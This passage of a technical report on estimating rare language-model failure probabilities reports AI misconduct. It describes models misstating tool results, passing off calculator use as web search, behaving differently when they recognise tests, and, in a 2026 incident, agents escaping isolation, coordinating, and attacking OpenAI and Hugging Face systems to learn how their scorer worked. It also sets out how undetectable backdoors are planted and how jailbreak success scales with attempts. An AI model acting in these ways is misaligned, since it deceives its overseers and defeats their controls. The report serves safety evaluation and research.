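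More generally, if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of queries without a success falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that a power law over attempts implies such a density near zero. They also explain an exception that Hughes and colleagues found, in which the success of attacks on Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. The attacks succeeded on every prompt within the allowed attempts, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the average.

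Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern for forecasting. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family for values between 0 and 1, and estimate its parameter α from n attempts per query. The forecast for N attempts is

share without a success after N = (share without a success after n) × (n/N)^α.

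Suppose attacks have succeeded on 80% of queries after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The remaining 20% shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, so the forecast after 1,000 attempts is 90%.

In tests on 159 harmful queries with three attack methods, two models and two judges, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method that used each query's observed success rate was off by 12 points. This method assigns a rate of zero to any query with no success in 100 attempts, although many of those queries succeed later. The ranking of the attacks could also change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request succeeded less often than trained attack suffixes on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth.

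Feng and colleagues warn that α describes the chosen set of queries and may differ for another set. The beta distribution also assigns no probability to p = 0 exactly, so the formula predicts that every query will eventually succeed. If the model could never produce a harmful reply to some queries, the real curve would level off.

This power law can't replace the forecast for new queries, because a developer who measures one tail of the distribution of elicitation probabilities learns little about the other. Success over many attempts at a fixed set of queries depends on the smallest probabilities, while the worst of many new queries depends on the largest.

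### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, published in May 2026, extends a trend across models instead of across queries. At each token, it mixes the logits of the model under test and a less safe variant of it, with weight α on the tested model and 1 − α on the variant, and samples from the result. As α rises from 0 to 1, the replies shift from those of the variant to those of the tested model.

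The tester measures how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at several values of α where compliance is common enough to count. Below a rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly linearly with α, so the tester extends the line to α = 1, which is the original model. If the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, and the original model's estimated rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

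The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a variant without its usual tendency to refuse. They took requests that the original model had not complied with in 100 attempts, and used the estimates to separate those that got at least one harmful reply in 100,000 attempts from those that got none. The method did this as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many replies.

The 30-fold saving applies to ranking requests, not to measuring their probabilities. If every estimate were 100 times too high, the ranking and the score would be the same. The developers also report that their method beat importance sampling. But their version of importance sampling drew whole replies from the less safe variant, without the mixing or switching that Angell and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't show whether the developers' method is better than the one Angell and colleagues used.

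The straight line is an empirical pattern, and it could fail if the two models misbehave in different ways. Suppose the original model gives a direct harmful answer once in a million replies, but includes the same information in a story once in 10,000. If the variant almost always answers directly, the trend will mostly reflect direct answers, and the estimate could be about 100 times too low. A tester can check for this on requests where the original model complies often enough to measure, though rarer failures may still behave differently.

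### A class of queries that the evaluation missed

In the earlier example, the top-1% value was 10⁻⁶ and the top-0.1% value was 10⁻⁴. Suppose one query in a million also makes the model fail every time, perhaps because it contains a hidden trigger. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest scores, the fitted line and the forecast don't change.

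| | Forecast from the line | With the rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Value that one query in a million reaches | 6.5% | 100% |
| Share of queries with p above 0.5 | 1 in 2.4 billion | about 1 in a million |

The forecast for dangerous queries is about 2,400 times too low. The condition for extreme value theory no longer holds, because enough queries will almost certainly include one with p = 1. The distribution of the maximum therefore converges to a single point instead of one of the three shapes. The evaluation contains no evidence of this, and the line can fit its ten points perfectly.

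Comparing the forecast with 100,000 further queries would probably not reveal the problem either. Each experiment in Jones and colleagues' misuse tests used queries from one set of instructions, so good results there are weak evidence that forecasts would be accurate for mixtures of very different queries. Logit Path Extrapolation doesn't help, because it changes the model and leaves the queries as they are.

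Without assumptions about the missing queries, the evaluation supports only the 3/n rule, which here would allow up to 3,000 queries in a million that always fail. A developer can separately test a class of queries they suspect, such as requests in a rare language, but not a trigger that nobody suspects.

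## Average-case probabilities and worst-case guarantees

If one query in a million contains a hidden trigger, the trigger adds at most 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability p. An attacker who knows the trigger can cause the failure every time. Three claims about a model are easy to confuse:

- **Average-case claim:** the failure probability is at most p when inputs come from a stated distribution.
- **Worst-case claim:** no input in a stated set causes the failure.
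- **Adversarial claim:** no attacker with stated resources can find an input that causes the failure.

Suppose an assistant reveals private records whenever a request contains a certain password of 12 lowercase letters and digits. There are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possible passwords. If every test request contains a random string of this kind, p is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the average-case claim holds for any limit a developer would set. The worst-case claim is false, because a request containing the password causes the failure. The adversarial claim depends on the attacker. A stranger with a billion guesses has about a 2 in 10 billion chance of finding the password. A former employee who remembers it needs only one request.

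A true worst-case claim implies the other two, as long as all inputs come from the stated set. The adversarial claim implies a weak average-case claim, since an attacker can try random inputs. If n random tries have at most a 5% chance of causing a failure, the failure probability p is at most about 0.05/n.

At temperatures above 0, a language model gives almost every possible reply some probability, so the worst-case claim is usually false as stated. A developer could claim instead that no input in the set has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶.

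### How far a bound survives a change of inputs

An average-case bound still says something about a new input distribution if no input becomes much more likely. Let D be the tested distribution, D′ the new one and q(x) the elicitation probability of input x. If D′(x) is at most K·D(x) for every x, then

p′ = Σ D′(x) q(x) ≤ K · Σ D(x) q(x) = K·p.

This holds for any model, and it also holds if p is replaced by an upper confidence bound on p. It can't be improved without further information, because all the failures might be among the inputs that became K times as likely.

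For example, suppose tests show that p is below 10⁻⁶ for traffic with 10% medical questions. A hospital then adopts the model, and the share rises to 30%, while the mix of questions within the medical and non-medical groups stays the same. Each medical question is now three times as likely and all others are less likely, so K is 3 and the new failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁶. A developer who expected this shift and wanted to stay below 10⁻⁶ would need nine million clean runs instead of three million.

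K grows quickly when many things change at once, because the factors multiply.

| Change in the inputs | K | Bound if p was 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions rise from 10% to 30% | 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 independent features, each with values up to 1.2 times as likely | 38 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 500 tokens, each up to 1.05 times as likely | 4 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| An attacker always sends one input that had probability 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | none |

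The bound cannot rule out a successful attack by someone who chooses inputs freely. An attacker who always sends input x has K = 1/D(x). If x always causes a failure, it contributes D(x) to p, so p is at least D(x) and the bound K·p is at least 1.

The same reasoning gives a limited guarantee for common inputs. Since D(x)q(x) is at most p, q(x) is at most p/D(x). With p below 10⁻⁶, an input that makes up one request in 10,000 has an elicitation probability below 1%. For an input rarer than one in a million, the bound does not rule out an elicitation probability of 1.

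Wu and Hilton say very small probabilities matter because of distribution shift, especially shift caused by attackers. If the failure probability p is 10⁻⁹, a shift that makes each input at most a thousand times more likely can raise it to at most 10⁻⁶. To rule out every attack on a deterministic model, p would have to be smaller than the probability of any single input, which is about 10⁻⁷⁷ for inputs of 256 random bits.

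### Undetectable backdoors

A dishonest developer can create the gap between average and worst case on purpose, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to secretly sell a service that gets any loan approved by changing a few small details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

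One way to do this uses digital signatures, a cryptographic tool in which a secret key creates signatures and a public key checks them. The company builds a signature checker into the classifier, which treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker approves the loan. Otherwise the classifier works normally. If one random string in 2¹²⁸ is a valid signature, p is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ on random inputs.

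Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input that activates this backdoor, even with the complete weights. Seeing earlier fraudulent applications doesn't help anyone forge a new one. The adversarial claim therefore holds for everyone except the key holder, although the worst-case claim is false. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

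The signature backdoor does not hide the checker, so an examiner might notice it in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor that is hidden from someone who can read the weights, in a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random. The company follows the honest training procedure but draws the random weights from a distribution that conceals a key. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish this network from an honest one. But anyone who sees how the company altered one application can alter others in the same way.

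### What backdoors rule out

Despite these results, one can still estimate p for ordinary inputs. An examiner who recognizes the signature checker can estimate p as 2⁻¹²⁸, much as in the SHA-256 example. With the hidden backdoor, the honest and dishonest networks have almost the same p on ordinary inputs, so one estimate can be accurate for both. But that estimate gives no information about what the key holder can do.

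The proof that a backdoor can be hidden rules out a general method for efficiently determining from the weights alone whether a network has a secret trigger. A defender needs additional information, such as the suspicious input or a record of the training.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who sees the input. An attacker chooses an input distribution and an ordinary function. After a trigger is drawn at random, the attacker changes the function's answer on the trigger while keeping its answers the same on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

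A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the function's behavior and raises an alarm if most of them disagree with the function on the given input. If the defender has only realistic computing power, then under cryptographic assumptions an attacker can hide a trigger in a general circuit so well that the defender does hardly better than guessing.

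ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies these results to a model that behaves well in training to pursue other aims later. ARC doubts that retraining would work on such a model, because the new models could develop the same hidden behavior. ARC is more hopeful about observing the training process, since a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily spot the backdoor.

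Attackers who can only add mislabeled examples to the training data are more limited. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) points out that if training on labeled examples can install a trigger rule, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn the rule by the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, training both installed and reconstructed an easily learned secret rule, but did no better than chance at either with a cryptographically hard rule. Poisoned labels alone are therefore unlikely to produce signature-like backdoors. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a tester who has never seen the failure doesn't have.

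### ARC's argument about hidden cues

ARC's case for estimating probabilities from internals has four premises:

1. A model could behave well in every test and cause harm only when it sees a certain cue.
2. A search over inputs may never produce that cue.
3. Testers can describe a distribution that gives the cue some probability, even if they can't produce an example.
4. The model's internals contain the mechanism that responds to the cue, so an estimator can give a harmful model a higher failure probability than a harmless one.

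Hilton illustrates this with the model that changes its behavior in 2032. A tester who only edits the dates in news articles may fail to trigger the change, because other details are inconsistent with the new date. The tester could instead randomize the president's name and other details, so that some unknown combination would trigger it. Suppose the estimator finds three neurons that each check one detail, and harm follows if all three are active. It can estimate the probability of this without ever finding an article that activates all three. ARC argues that the estimate need not be precise, because a harmless model is very unlikely to take a complex catastrophic action by accident.

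The evidence for the first premise shows that such models can exist. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes language models that researchers deliberately trained to act maliciously when given a cue, and the behavior survived safety training. The paper doesn't show that ordinary training would produce this behavior. ARC also notes that a harmful model could act at random, with a low, constant probability, instead of waiting for a cue. This could work because the model will handle far more inputs after release than in testing. Ordinary repeated tests can bound that probability.

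The second premise is clearly true for some cues, such as an input with a particular hash. It is less certain when the cue is the year 2032, because the model could mistake a test for the real thing. ARC expects such mistakes but thinks they could be too rare for a search to find.

The third premise has drawn stronger objections. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, thinks it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and harder still to predict which distribution will contain the cue that triggers a failure. He repeats an example from Paul Christiano in which a model misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can check the factors instantly, but a random 1,024-bit number has only about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of them, so even a perfect estimate of the failure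 probability would be too small to notice.

Hilton suggests that an estimator might accept an indirect description, such as "inputs whose hash starts with many zeros". A tester could similarly ask about inputs that contain the correct factors, but would have to think of this cue first. ARC acknowledges that its proposed distributions would miss some cases. It hopes to give the estimator all the information the model has about its future inputs, but Matolcsi has not yet seen a proposed solution.

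Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise. Matolcsi imagines a model that fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. Multiplying the three frequencies gives the correct failure probability only if the properties are independent, and the weights may not show whether they are, because any correlation depends on the users. ARC replies that an estimator needs only the knowledge the model has, which should be enough to detect deliberate harm. Matolcsi answers that this standard helps little with accidental failures, because the model probably doesn't know how often they occur. He also couldn't explain the phrase "what the model knows" after a year at ARC.

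Another objection is that accurately estimating such probabilities is at least NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it in every case. Suppose a model fails when its input satisfies 100 logical conditions, each of the form "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄". A random input satisfies each condition with probability 7/8, so assuming independence gives a failure probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is the correct average over randomly chosen conditions, but it could be far off if training selected the conditions. ARC replies that the training process had the information needed to select them, so an estimator that follows training could use that information too.

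ARC has not built such an estimator. It considers its early proposal to model a network one layer at a time fundamentally flawed. If a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no function in two layers and checks that the answers match, they always match, but the layer-by-layer method estimates the probability of a match at 50%. Even very small trained networks are difficult to explain fully. ARC's *AlgZoo* offers networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenging test cases. An estimator needs an explanation that captures the dangerous mechanism, but people don't have to be able to understand that explanation.

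### When a probability is more useful than a proof

A worst-case proof would avoid these difficulties, but proofs are practical only for small input sets and simple properties. The proof tool ERAN ran out of time on Baluta and colleagues' largest image classifiers, even though it only had to consider small changes to one image. Newer tools may handle larger networks, but proving that no prompt makes a chatbot give harmful advice would also require a precise definition of "harmful advice".

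Proof methods that track the range of every activation can also be too pessimistic. If a unit adds 256 activations that each lie between −1 and 1, its range is −256 to 256, so the method cannot exclude a value above 60. If the activations are independent and evenly spread, the probability of such a value is below 10⁻¹⁰. That estimate could be much too low if the activations are correlated, although the proven range would still hold.

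Goldwasser and colleagues describe a worst-case guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's size. The bank adds random noise to an application several times and averages the classifier's answers. Two applications that differ by much less than the noise get nearly the same average, so a small manipulation can't change the decision, whatever backdoor the classifier contains. The guarantee fails if the company designs its backdoor around larger changes. Adding more noise protects against larger manipulations but makes the decisions less accurate.

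When no proof is available, we can still compare models by their failure probabilities. If one model fails on 10⁻⁴ of ordinary requests and another on 10⁻⁹, the difference matters to ordinary users, but an attacker could still find the second model's failures easier to trigger.

Probabilities also let a developer set a budget for total risk. Suppose the budget is 10⁻⁶ per reply and the developer has an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁷ for each of three kinds of failure. The chance of any of them is at most 6 × 10⁻⁷, even if they are correlated, so the total stays within budget under a shift with K up to about 1.7. If each bound has 95% confidence, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

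## From estimates in development to behavior in deployment

A risk budget only works if the released model fails about as often as the tests suggested. In each example below, a developer measures a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ before release, but something is different in deployment.

- The inputs change. All the failures occur on tax questions, which make up 1% of the test inputs. In tax season their share rises to 5%, and the failure probability rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The K·p bound from the previous section covers this only if the developer allowed for K = 5.
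- The tools and surroundings differ. The developer tests a payment agent with a mock payment system that always responds at once. The real system times out on one payment in 1,000, and the agent then pays twice in one case out of 100. This adds 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability.
- The model recognizes tests. It never fails on a request it recognizes as a test, but fails on one in 100,000 others. If it recognizes 90% of the test requests, the measured rate is 10⁻⁶ and the rate for real users is 10⁻⁵.
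- The model or its safeguards change. A filter blocks 99% of harmful replies during the tests. The developer later replaces it with a faster filter that blocks 90%, so ten times as many harmful replies reach users.
- Failures are not independent. One batch in a million hits a fault in a shared service, which makes all 1,000 agents in the batch fail. The rate per agent is still 10⁻⁶, but failures arrive 1,000 at a time.

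### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has tried to measure the gap between forecast and deployed rates with a method called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it tests a new model on conversations that users had with an older one:

1. Draw logged conversations at random and cut each one off after a user's message.
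2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior and add them to the list of events.
4. Have a judge (here GPT-5 Thinking) label the replies that show each event. The share it labels is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It excluded API traffic, conversations with attachments, and conversations from business customers or from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

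The main test covered 20 behaviors of GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, including retrospective ones for earlier models, but notes that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger.

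| Behavior (cases per 100,000 replies) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate of GPT-5.2 | Measured rate of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 23 | 45 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |

The forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, which means using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast for misstated tool results was almost exactly right, although their rate had tripled since GPT-5.2.

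### Comparison with simpler forecasts

Before release, OpenAI had also tested its models on difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a disallowed-content behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the tests on difficult prompts did so in seven.

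However, the simulation scored slightly worse on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors. Based on the published rates, the median error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. The largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the previous model's rates.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because the old rate is always wrong by at least that factor in those cases. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change.

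OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the measured rates. The published results use the April forecasts, with two errors in the comparison methods corrected later. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not beat the old rates either.

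### Where the errors came from

To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own logged conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in deployment, so any difference from the real rates, apart from sampling noise, came from the simulated environment. They measured the effect of the changed inputs by comparing this run with the one on GPT-5.2's conversations.

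The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the live product. They have since corrected this difference. The two sources of error can also partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate by luck.

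Changed inputs had a small effect here, but they may matter more for other releases. These models followed one another within months and served similar uses, whereas a new tool could attract requests that don't appear in old logs. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't capture how users respond to the new model. However, simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

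OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 conversations, roughly the number taken from GPT-5.2, would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling. The rates they measured for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so the results are not evidence that estimates near 10⁻⁶ would be accurate.

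### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the tester wants to forecast, so many developers use mock tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank does this for customer-service agents. In these tests, any tool that would change stored data returns an invented response in the right format, so the tests don't cover delays, stored data or side effects.

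OpenAI used a language model to simulate the tool responses and gave it the original run, the code files as they were at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. The data were about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees.

GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it, where 50% would be chance. GPT-5.4 had also produced the simulations, and a stronger model might still notice differences. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at about the same rates in the simulation as in its real runs. Williams and colleagues published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but no comparison with its later behavior.

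### What outsiders can check

OpenAI selected the traffic, ran the simulation, supplied the judge and measured the outcome. Outsiders can compare the registered forecasts with the published rates and recalculate the scores, but they can't check the rates without access to the logs.

Agreement between the forecast and the measured rate also doesn't show that the judge was right. Because the same judge labeled the simulated and the real replies, its errors affect both rates. If a behavior never occurred but the judge wrongly flagged 10 in every 100,000 replies, the two rates would still agree. An independent auditor could test for this by having people label a random sample of the flagged and unflagged replies.

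Outsiders can run a weaker version of the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations for each of three models. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave more often, the WildChat estimates were right in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

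Outside testers usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which the judge used to detect dishonesty. Without the reasoning, the average error for this group of behaviors on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI could make its claims easier to verify by letting an auditor draw the samples and run the judge on private traffic.

### How evaluation awareness biases a rate

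Let a be the share of test inputs that the model recognizes as tests. The measured failure rate is then

a × (rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

If the model never fails when it recognizes a test, only the other runs provide evidence. With a = 99%, three million clean runs count as only 30,000, and the 95% upper bound on the failure probability in unrecognized runs is 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶. If the model recognizes exactly those tests on which it would otherwise fail, the runs provide no evidence about those failures.

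Replayed conversations should reduce this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations. It labeled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as evaluations, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. But in the simulated traffic, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continues conversations that contain another model's replies, which could reveal that it is being tested. The classification task also measures whether a model can identify a test when asked, and the model may not have considered whether it was being tested while answering the user.

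Testers often look for statements such as "this is probably a test" in a model's written reasoning. The number of such statements can fall even as models get better at recognizing tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested unprompted in 11.0% of runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%.

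A model's activations might reveal that it recognizes an evaluation even when it doesn't say so. To test this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. Three families of methods failed to predict the symbol reliably from the model's activations, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues. When told that it belonged to the fictional family of models that use the symbol, the model added it to 99.7% of answers on a multiple-choice exam but only 2.6% on StrongREJECT, so a recognition rate measured on one test can't be assumed to hold on another.

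### Does recognition change behavior?

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's written reasoning about being tested affects its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments that changed this reasoning. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that such reasoning reduced covert actions, and Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found only a limited effect on the answers of open models.

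These experiments change the text of the reasoning, so they can miss the effect of a model recognizing a test without saying so. Other researchers instead suppress the activations associated with this recognition. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content reduced the model's comments about being tested and increased its misaligned behavior.

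The increase doesn't prove that recognizing tests had made the model behave better, because the same activations may affect its behavior directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found such a direct effect in the open model QwQ-32B. When they held 5,000 neurons linked to comments about testing at their usual values, the model nearly stopped making those comments and also refused less often. The loss of the comments explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from a part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal directly. A tester who took the lower refusal rate as the rate in deployment could therefore overestimate the danger.

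Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that another open model, Qwen3-32B, complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety. Correcting every measured rate upward would therefore be wrong for some tests.

Nobody has published a reliable correction factor, and there is no direct evidence for failures with probabilities near 10⁻⁶. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for developers, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals to counter its awareness of being tested, whether stated or unstated. Given the results of Donnelly and colleagues, this access would help testers look for such awareness but would not yet let them detect it reliably.

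### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents at a time, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. The failures could be independent, or a shared cause could make every agent in a batch fail together.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per batch | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of 100 failures or more | below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 0.1% |

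When failures share a cause, most batches contain none. After 100 batches, there is a 90% chance that no agent has failed. A tester who then treated the 100,000 runs as independent would report an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 33 times below the true rate. Counting each batch as one trial gives a correct bound of about 3%.

Even weak dependence matters in large groups. If any two agents' outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then N agents measure the failure rate about as precisely as

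N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.01, that is about 91. Copies of the same model easily become correlated, since they have the same weights and often the same instructions, tools and safeguards. They can also influence each other.

Many agents failed together in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

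The agents' behavior had several common causes. Many agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they could exchange messages through shared infrastructure. Most of the activity came from one internal model. In a summary of the investigation, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research attributes about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names. One agent also coordinated much of the work. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received assignments that originated with it.

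The failure rate depends on which agents we count. The 700 were 58% of the agents in contact with each other but at most 3.5% of those launched, if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. Neither figure is the chance that an agent would join such an attack on its own. We also can't tell from one incident how often a mass failure would happen. To estimate that, a tester would have to run whole groups with the same opportunities to communicate and count each group as one trial. METR's counts are approximate because its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records and some activity was missing from the data.

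These agents knew they were being tested. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so in this case knowing about the test contributed to the harm.

### Monitoring after release

After release, a developer can update the estimate with real failures. A simple method treats the earlier estimate as if it came from A failures in B uses. After k failures in n real uses, the new estimate is

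(A + k)/(B + n).

Suppose the developer predicted a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and gives that prediction the same weight as observing one failure in a million uses. If monitoring then finds 30 failures in 10 million uses, the estimate rises to 31 in 11 million, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. If the monitor catches only half of all failures, the true count is probably about 60 and the estimate is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. A forecast that could be wrong by a factor of 20 deserves little weight, so the deployment data should soon outweigh it. However, if the 30 failures shared a cause, they are closer to one observation than to 30.

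The update also requires records of when conditions changed. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that stores the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions for every decision their vehicle monitor makes. With such a log, an assessor can separate the evidence for a new version from the evidence for the old one. Behavior can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many behaviors varied more during one model's release than between successive models, possibly in part because OpenAI changed the models' instructions.

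Monitoring reduces harm only if someone acts on its alerts in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on June 27. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

OpenAI measured the rate of calculator hacking on traffic from the second and third weeks after release and found that its forecast had been 21 times too low. The late discovery was tolerable because OpenAI could still correct the behavior. But if a single failure would cause irreversible harm, developers can't wait to observe one before correcting the behavior, even in a staged deployment.

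A clean record doesn't solve this either. The 3/n rule requires three billion uses without an irreversible event to bound its probability at 10⁻⁹ per use. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, there is a 95% chance that the event happens during those uses.

Monitoring is more useful for warning signs that precede harm, such as when a safeguard blocks an agent's attempt to delete a database. The probability of the harmful event is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the safeguard fails to block it. Monitoring can measure how often attempts occur, and the developer can test the safeguard separately with simulated attempts. The resulting estimate is too low if the safeguard misses real attempts more often than simulated ones, for instance because the agent uses a method that the safeguard doesn't recognize.

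## Training a model to lower its estimated failure probability

Monitoring and safeguards limit the harm from failures that still happen. A developer could also try to make failures rarer by training the model to lower an estimate of its failure probability p. This training could help with failures that ordinary training never encounters, but it can also lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

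### Why ordinary training misses rare failures

Developers usually train a network by gradient descent. They run it on a batch of inputs, calculate a loss that is higher for worse outputs, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the average loss. Inputs outside the batch don't affect the adjustment.

Suppose a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and training uses 10,000 batches of 1,000 inputs. Each batch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the failure, and there is a 90% chance that no batch does, in which case the failure never contributes to the gradient. Its probability may still fall, since a model that learns to refuse common harmful requests may also refuse rare ones. But a failure with a separate cause, such as a hidden trigger, would probably remain.

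Assigning a higher loss to a rare failure doesn't make it appear more often in training. Suppose the failure occurs on one input in 10⁸ and has a loss of 10⁸, while ordinary inputs have an average loss of 1. The failure then accounts for half of the true average loss, but with batches of 1,000 inputs, about 99,999 batches in 100,000 don't contain it. The one that does causes an enormous adjustment based on a single example. Wu and colleagues argue that training a model to lower a calculated estimate of the failure's probability could make it avoid the failure even if the failure never occurs during training.

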